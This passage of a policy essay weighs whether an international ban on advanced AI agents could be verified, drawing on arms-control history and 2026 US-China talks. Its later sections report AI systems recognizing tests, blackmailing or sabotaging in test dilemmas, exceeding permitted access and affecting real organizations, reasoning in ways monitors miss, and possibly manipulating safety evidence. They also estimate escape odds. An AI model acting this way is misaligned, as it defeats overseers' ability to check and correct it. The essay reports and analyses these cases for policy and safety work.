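Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help, some much closer to ready than others. Governments could introduce interviews, whistleblower schemes and signed statements from employees without new technology. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also be based at the organizations they monitor, as resident inspectors have been at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

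Some of the precedents are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected member can't refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The CIA and the NSA require lie-detector tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests work.

For companies that declare their work, Scher considers automated code review the most promising method. Programmers already use AI tools to look for bugs, and a similar tool could look for forbidden experiments and report only what it found, so inspectors wouldn't have to read trade secrets. Engineers would still have to show that the tool reviewed all the code and that nobody could trick it. Signed statements that no forbidden research is going on could be used today, but Scher admits they would not stop a competent cheat.

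Inspectors could also look for the results of hidden research. A group might develop a better training method on a few chips, but it would eventually want a bigger cluster to see whether it worked at scale. If inspectors reviewed the code for every training run at monitored sites, they could refuse any run that used a new method. They could test new models too. A model that performed much better than its training compute could explain would suggest hidden research. However, models increasingly recognize tests, which makes the results less reliable.

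### When AI systems do the research

The 2025 proposals relied on frontier research needing many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide do work that matters to frontier AI. A government could interview many of them, and would notice if the best ones suddenly disappeared into a secret programme.

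Suppose 300 people know about a forbidden project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 95%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Both figures are probably too high, because people don't decide independently and a government would choose loyal ones. But the difference between them shows how much less the proposals could rely on insiders' reports if AI systems replaced researchers.

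Scher draws the same conclusion. Until AI systems can do AI research, a covert project needs experts and compute. Afterwards it needs only compute, and hidden chips can run the AI systems that design experiments as well as the experiments themselves. This is no longer a distant possibility, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research in August. Baker and colleagues expect that a covert project would still need some people, for example to build and maintain the data centres, and those people could reveal it.

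Scher would try to stop developers from building models able to do such research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data. That would have been easier before coding agents became a major product. Scher also concedes that nobody can currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so inspectors couldn't be sure that a permitted model was safe to leave unmonitored.

AI systems could also help inspectors. People object less to constant surveillance of software than of scientists. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden work and report it. A hidden project would then need somebody to remove that training, and that person might become a whistleblower. Scher and Thiergart think a version of this is feasible for present models after a few years of work. They compare doing it for much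 more capable models to the problem of alignment.

### How weak checks combine

No single check is likely to find a small covert project, but several weak checks together can have a fairly good chance. As an invented example, suppose that in one year chip records have a 30% chance of exposing a project, satellites and power records 20%, foreign spies 30%, interviews 10% and whistleblowers 40%. If the checks are independent, the chance that all of them miss the project is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 21%. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 79%, compared with 40% for whistleblowers alone.

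This affects how much a state can trust its rival. If a state begins 70% confident that its rival is complying and sees no sign of cheating for a year, its confidence should rise to about 92%, leaving false alarms aside. In the earlier game between two states, a state that expected to be at its rival's mercy if it lost the race needed 79% confidence to keep refraining, so a year without signs of cheating would give it enough confidence to do so.

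But the rival may need three months instead of a year, and the same checks would then have only about a 32% chance of catching it in time. If the checks found nothing in those three months, the state's confidence that there is no hidden project would rise to 77%, slightly less than it needs.

If each check also has a 5% chance per year of raising a false alarm about an honest country, five checks will produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Governments could wait until two checks raised alarms, which would cut the chance of a false accusation to about 2%, but would also cut the chance of catching a real project from 79% to 39%. A sensible compromise is to treat one alarm as grounds for questions and a visit, and to save sanctions or sabotage for cases where other evidence supports the alarm.

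The most doubtful assumption is that the detection methods are independent. A government that runs a secret project also controls the sales records, the electricity company and the officials whom inspectors interview, so the checks that rely on them could all fail together. Foreign spies, and whistleblowers who can reach safety abroad, are more valuable than their individual percentages suggest because they don't depend on that government's cooperation.

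### Which builders the checks would catch

The four kinds of defector would meet very different obstacles.

| Check | Covert state project | Open holdout | Established company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Limits growth, but not existing stocks | Limits supply from members | Effective | Little use |
| Locating chips already sold | Partly effective | Weak without access | Effective | Little use |
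| Monitoring declared chips | Only if it uses them | No | Effective | Only if it rents them |
| Searching for hidden sites | Large sites only | Shows how far it has got | Rarely needed | No |
| Monitoring people and research | Sometimes, less as AI takes over | Spying only | Mostly effective | Only those who publish or boast |

Inspectors would probably catch an established company that broke the rules on a significant scale, if its government wanted them to. They would have more trouble finding small experiments disguised as permitted work.

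For an open holdout, the checks matter more for estimating how much time others have than for discovering the project. Satellites and spies could follow its construction.

Verification is least certain against a covert state project. It might well expose a project that needed new chips, a large site and hundreds of scientists. A project that already had a few thousand chips and a model able to do research would have a good chance of staying hidden, at least for the few months it might need. The checks would therefore work much better if governments started counting chips before such stockpiles or such models were common. Barnett warns that nobody will know in advance when it will be too late, and recommends starting now because tracking chips is much less burdensome than a halt.

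Almost nothing in the table would detect a small group running a downloaded model on its own machines. Even if governments had banned new releases at the start of December 2026, small groups would have had models about as good as the best closed ones from the spring or summer of that year.

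## Whether states would agree and keep to a ban

Inspectors can visit a data centre only if a government lets them in, and an alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. Past bans offer some evidence of whether governments do either.

Most members of these treaties appear to have complied, but many of them either never much wanted what the treaties banned or couldn't have made it. An AI ban would depend most on the few states most able to build advanced agents, so the better comparison is with states that had both the means and a motive to cheat.

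### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which worked on weapons under the cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

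In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. Firm evidence of a Soviet biological weapons programme came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

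Russia faced very few consequences for breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. It agreed in September 1992 to let American and British teams visit its laboratories, but the teams never got into the main military sites, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme.

This history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. If only 1,000 of the 60,000 people knew enough to expose the programme, one decisive defection in the 16 years after 1973 is a rate of one per 16,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 300 insiders would have about a 2% chance of exposure in a given year, compared with 95% in the earlier invented example. A single defection is weak evidence for any rate, and Soviet scientists had unusually good reasons to keep quiet. Still, a covert AI project would probably choose its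 staff with similar care.

Biological weapons were also easier to give up than AI agents would be, because agents are useful every day, while biological weapons act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the army that uses them. The United States renounced them in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. Violations are about equally hard to detect in both cases, since a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union broke the treaty on a huge scale, but it is not known to have used the weapons in war after joining, so the harm was limited. An agent that escaped control could do harm without anyone deciding to use it.

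### Iraq, North Korea and the states that complied

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The others promised not to build any and accepted inspections, and in return they could have civilian nuclear technology.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six bombs it had built outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996. American protection and pressure partly explain this restraint, for example in South Korea and Taiwan, but these cases show that governments sometimes give up a weapon they value.

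Iraq cheated by enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in June 1981. International inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the material Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in other buildings at the same site. The programme had run for ten years when inspectors discovered it in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. They then destroyed it. In 1997 the inspectors' agency adopted stronger inspection powers, which states may choose to accept. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly on the claim that it had restarted its weapons programmes, but found no active nuclear programme.

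North Korea is a more worrying case because inspectors caught it quickly and it still built nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, their chemical analysis showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. A deal in October 1994 froze plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that it had around 50 warheads by 2025.

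Other governments had 14 years between the first good evidence and the first test, but they didn't prevent the test. They had no response that was both strong enough and safe enough to use. A state that violated an AI ban and already had nuclear weapons would be even harder to coerce.

Advanced agents resemble nuclear bombs in their military value, but a country that forgoes agents also gives up civilian uses such as office software and drug research. Nuclear projects are also easier to detect because they need reactors or enrichment plants. Seismographs around the world record a test explosion, whereas a new agent can start work without any signal that outsiders could pick up. The consequences of one violation also differ. North Korea's neighbours have lived with its bombs because the threat of retaliation restrains its leaders, but that threat would not restrain an agent its owner no longer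 controlled.

An AI ban would require more of the strongest states than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. The treaty commits the five original nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but more than fifty years after it took effect, all five still have nuclear weapons. A ban on advanced agents would have to bind the United States and China from the start.

### The illegal CFC-11

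The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Developing countries, including China, had to end production by 2010.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then, campaigners had found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and later measurements showed that emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level in 2019. The cheating went unreported for about five years and ended within two years of being exposed.

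This is the most encouraging of these cases, and the least like a race to build agents. Foam makers had legal substitutes that cost only somewhat more. As far as anyone knows, the government wasn't cheating, and it lost little by enforcing the rule. Scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure the gas in their own air without China's permission, whereas a hidden training run leaves no comparable trace across borders. The damage was also gradual, since a few years of extra emissions only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery.

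The closest AI equivalent is a company that breaks the rules in a country whose government wants to enforce them. Non-agentic AI would help most if it could replace agents as easily as other chemicals replaced CFC-11, but that looks unlikely for software and hacking.

The hidden Soviet, Iraqi and Chinese violations took between 5 and 17 years to be discovered, while the hypothetical AI violations discussed earlier took between 12 weeks and 18 months to succeed. Modern intelligence may detect violations sooner, and inspectors in North Korea found cheating almost at once. But an AI ban would need either much faster detection than most of these treaties achieved, or limits so low that a violator would still need years to succeed.

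### Why inspection can make a state less safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examine why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though both could save money and be no worse off. They argue that inspections often can't reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying without revealing so much that they threaten its security.

Suppose one could score an inspection from 0 to 100 by how much it reveals. If China needs a score of 60 before it trusts American compliance, and the United States can't safely reveal more than 40, they can't reach a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. They can reach one only by reducing how much China needs to see or increasing how much the United States can safely reveal.

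Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Those rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had reason for its fears. American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country.

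Inspections of data centres can expose several secrets of this kind. The location of the power and cooling equipment would help a saboteur choose targets, and details of how the operator protects its models may help somebody steal them. Inspections may also show that a rival is close behind, which, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found, can lead both sides to cut safety. China has another reason to be reluctant, because an honest count might reveal smuggled American chips and lead Washington to tighten its controls.

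States most readily accept inspections that reveal only what a rival can already see. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their 1972 missile limits with satellites they were already flying. For AI, this would mean starting with large data centres, which are visible from above. States would be less willing to accept checks on small sites or on the work inside a data centre, because those checks expose more.

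Carefully designed inspections can also make a state willing to reveal more. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for nearly 13 years. They checked what came out of the gate but had no general right to enter the factory. Devices that record what passes in and out of a data centre without revealing its contents would work on the same principle. But a finished model fits on a disk, so it would be easier to smuggle out than a missile, which is too large to hide in an ordinary lorry.

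A ban on agents would make some secrets less sensitive, since methods for training stronger models are worth less if nobody may use them, but data centres would remain just as easy to bomb. The ban might also fail before anyone discussed equipment, as a proposed inspection system for biological weapons did in 2001. The United States rejected that system after more than six years of talks, partly because it feared exposing the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies.

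### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the Chinese and U.S. governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the term doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

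Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel for the United States and China to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. But the White House didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the governments still hadn't told the public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

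The channel could still prevent a war. If an American agent escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. But a government running a secret project would have no reason to report an accident through the channel, so it does little to expose cheating.

Bessent expected the United States and China to use the November exchange to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they favoured at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

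The most specific result was an understanding between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the rule as covering only "major" military operations, which would hardly include a drone choosing its own target. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Outsiders can't tell from the damage whether a person approved a strike, and an officer who approves every suggestion would satisfy the rule without restraining anything.

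None of this limits what either country may train or run. Three days before the summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, a ban will need its cooperation in controlling the chips its factories make, and export controls do nothing to secure that cooperation.

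### The other initiatives of 2026

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A ban could not survive without the United States and China, though it could survive without most of the countries that signed.

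On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

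The United States will resist both plans. It has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". The United States could accept a voluntary compact more easily than a binding one, but a voluntary compact would be less useful as a ban.

Days before the Shenzhen summit, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.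 It shows that people close to power in China can discuss the danger openly, which a treaty would require, but it doesn't commit the government to anything.

The only proposal here for a substantial ban is American. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). One of Casar's priorities for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to pass either measure over a presidential veto.

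| Initiative | What it restricts | Who is bound | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Nothing | Nobody, beyond a promise to talk | No checks |
| US-China incident channel | Nothing | Both governments, but their duty to report is undefined | No public method |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Major military action without a human | Both governments, through their leaders' word | No public method |
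| Paris Call | No development; signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Those who signed | Outside testers, but no common limits or deadlines |
| Guterres's call | Nothing yet | Nobody | Independent oversight, if states create it |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Independent checks, if states agree to them |
| *Qiushi* essay | Nothing | Nobody | No checks |
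| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, its precursors and advanced development, if it passes | Developers under American law | Presumably a new federal AI department |

To answer the lone-builder objection, a ban would have to set a limit that inspectors can measure, bind both the United States and China, allow each to carry out inspections in the other's territory, and include an agreed response to cheating. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to setting such a limit, but it would bind only the United States. The agreements between the two countries do not limit development. No initiative in the table would allow either country to inspect the other's data centres.

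*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree now on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which steps of development they would slow or pause when the signs appeared. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims only to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying.

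This seems easier to negotiate than an immediate ban, because neither side has to stop anything on the day it signs. The difficulty comes when a warning sign appears. Claude's fast-growing share of Anthropic's model research already sounds a lot like the growth Wagman describes, but a company could dispute the measurement, and a rival government would have to look inside the company to settle the dispute. An agreement based on warning signs only postpones the argument about inspections.

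### Whether a shock could change this quickly

The best argument that positions can change quickly begins with Trump. On September 24 he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). By November 20 he was promising "joint guardrails", a large change in language, although nobody has defined the guardrails.

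In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning, and the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns. The newsletter *ai 185 preference cascade* describes people finally admitting they thought AI might kill everyone. In a preference cascade, many people privately hold a view but stay quiet because everyone else seems to disagree. Once a few speak up, the rest find it safer to join them, so opinion can appear to change suddenly. China may also be open to persuasion. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks. A new Chinese safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

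Governments have also acted quickly after earlier scares. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and by August 1963 the nuclear powers involved had signed a treaty against testing weapons in the air, in space and under water. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to warn each other of nuclear accidents. British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. An AI accident that killed thousands of people in both countries might have a similar effect, especially if diplomats had already drafted an agreement. The test ban came quickly partly because negotiators had been working on one since 1958.

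The best argument against expecting rapid change draws on some of the same history. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground and kept building weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. Chernobyl led to a duty to report nuclear accidents, but not to a worldwide ban on reactors. In both cases governments adopted measures that required little sacrifice and kept the technology they valued.

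The response to the first serious AI scares has so far fit this pattern. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the US and Chinese governments agreed to talk and to warn each other, but kept competing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", and cites analysts who said economic and military competition made substantial cooperation unlikely soon. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump again opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

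Warnings about AI can also increase suspicion. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some of them as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The suspicion has some basis, since many Americans who want to slow AI also want to keep chips from China. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry.

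A government could take a shocking incident as proof that agents endanger everyone, or as proof that they are powerful weapons it must have. It could also deny that an agent was responsible. After anthrax leaked from a military facility in 1979 and killed people in Sverdlovsk, a large city, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade.

On this record, a serious incident could plausibly bring stricter testing, a working alert system and perhaps a register of large data centres within a year. A ban with inspectors in both countries would probably take much longer. The 1963 test ban needed no inspectors on anyone's territory, and the Soviet Union didn't accept regular on-site inspections of its missile forces until 1987, 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis. A frightened government can move faster than that, but only if the threat leaves time to negotiate.

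## Whether coordination is more tractable than alignment

Alignment, like a ban, is vulnerable to defection, because an alignment method doesn't protect anyone from a builder who doesn't use it. Solving alignment therefore may not be the easier way to avoid disaster, even if a ban with inspectors in both countries is many years away.

### An alignment method that others can skip

The temptation to skip alignment depends on the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win a race, with the earlier game's payoffs of 3 for winning, 0 for losing and −10 for a catastrophe. If both align their agents and no catastrophe occurs, each averages 1.5. If one skips alignment and this adds a 5% chance of catastrophe, its average payoff rises only if it wins more than about 70% of the races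 that don't end in catastrophe. Saving a few weeks is unlikely to improve its odds that much, but saving a year easily could.

By some measures, the alignment tax is small. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working by itself, retrained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. For each kind, it found a fix that improved scores on public tests without making the model less capable.

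In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A company whose rivals are months behind can't delay that long by itself. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with government help where the law makes that difficult, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He still thinks nobody can stop AI, but his plan for aligning it now depends on others slowing down.

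Defection is a smaller problem for alignment than for a ban. Somebody who breaks a ban gains all the new agents' capabilities while others have none of them. If everyone else has aligned agents, somebody who skips alignment avoids only the alignment tax, and gets an agent that may act against its owner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. But a rival would find it harder to check that an agent is aligned than to count chips.

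### How long a halt has to last

Most proposals for a halt would end it once somebody has solved alignment, so governments would have to maintain it for as long as alignment research takes. If that is forty years rather than five, the halt has to outlast several generations of leaders. The length of a permanent ban would not depend on alignment research, but governments would have to maintain it forever.

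A halt might also slow the alignment research it is meant to allow time for. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. He compares aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and the MIRI draft would leave them available for study. But researchers couldn't find out whether a method still worked on a much stronger model until somebody built one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that the hardest alignment problems will appear only at levels of capability where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. That is a good reason to stop before then, but it is also a reason to doubt that research on weaker models would ever be enough.

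### Whether anyone can measure progress

Outsiders can follow much of the progress towards a halt. They can see which governments have signed, how many data centres those governments have declared and whether inspectors have visited, although they might miss a hidden project.

Progress on alignment is harder to see. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that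 its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

That makes the low rating weak evidence that alignment is going well, because limited capability protects only temporarily. Anthropic's rating had also risen from "very low" since its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company considers it very unlikely that one of its models is severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. If one were, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its other precautions would prevent a catastrophe. Its argument therefore depends heavily on tests that a model might recognize as tests.

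Even honestly reported test results can mislead. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set to about 1%. But training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem nearly solved.

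Kutasov and colleagues then made real progress by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the previous one and much less like the test, yet it worked as well on the test and better on an audit. They concluded that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing it good behaviour alone.

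Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, was less encouraging in December. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some training generalizes much better than other training, but it suggests that Anthropic had not found a general solution seven months later.

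Lindsey also reported that models are becoming harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems may also eventually produce much of the safety evidence, and Anthropic warns in its Responsible Scaling Policy that they might then be able to manipulate it.

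Coordination is easier to measure than alignment, but the advantage shrinks if the agreement depends on judging what AI can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company, but much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Washington and Beijing could certainly disagree about a threshold if a friendly evaluator and a cooperative company can.

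### What partial success is worth

A joint American and Chinese halt might gain a couple of years, which is close to the extra time Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Such a partial halt is therefore worth a lot to people who think alignment is nearly within reach, but little to those who think it needs decades.

The value of partial alignment depends on how much harm one failure can do. An office agent that misbehaves in 1% of difficult situations is much better than one that misbehaves in 22%. But suppose a superintelligent agent has 1,000 opportunities to escape human control and a 1% chance of taking each one. It will almost certainly take at least one. To reduce the chance of any escape to about 0.1%, developers would have to reduce the chance per opportunity to one in a million. This calculation treats the opportunities as independent, which is too pessimistic if a model that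 resists one temptation tends to resist similar ones.

Success in aligning current models may also fail to carry over to later ones. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, made this point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over a typical person's, but he was still very worried about future models.

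Partial alignment works best alongside a cap on agents' capabilities, because current alignment methods make existing agents safer to use, and the cap keeps anyone from building stronger agents on which those methods might fail.

### Whether people can recover from failure

Developers have so far been able to correct alignment failures, though not always quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, which took place in January and was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts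 and found nothing else as serious.

The British test that contributed to Anthropic's pause in training was a separate case. The AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

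People could fix these problems because the models did nothing effective to prevent the fixes. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. Developers learn a lot from failures like the ones in 2026, but they may not be able to learn from a failure on that scale.

A broken treaty usually leaves more room for recovery than failed alignment does, as long as the violation is detected in time. If inspectors catch a violator early, other members can stop the project, tighten the rules or, at worst, go back to racing. But if nobody notices in time, the result may be a dangerous agent built in secret and in a hurry.

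### What delay does to each task

Delay helps alignment research if capabilities stand still, because researchers can test more ideas on the same models, but hurts it if capabilities keep growing. After a year that brings much stronger models that reason without writing anything down, researchers may be further behind than when it began. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

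Delay mostly makes a halt harder, because cheating gets easier as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development. It may help politically, because governments will have seen more accidents, but they may also have more money and military power invested in agents.

Coordination and alignment therefore have different deadlines. Governments that want to be able to halt AI later have to start counting chips now, whereas alignment researchers would benefit from a halt at any time before dangerous agents are built. Someone who thinks alignment is the easier task could still reasonably want verification work to start first.

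### An illustrative comparison

Suppose researchers have a 70% chance of learning to align agents in time. If they succeed, there is an 80% chance that every builder adopts the method. The chance of both is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

Suppose governments have agreed to a halt that has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95¹⁰) and about a 36% chance of lasting twenty. The halt is therefore slightly more likely to last ten years than alignment is to succeed without a halt, but much less likely to last twenty.

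The break-even rate is the yearly risk of collapse at which a halt has a 56% chance of lasting. For a halt of n years, it is 1 − 0.56^(1/n).

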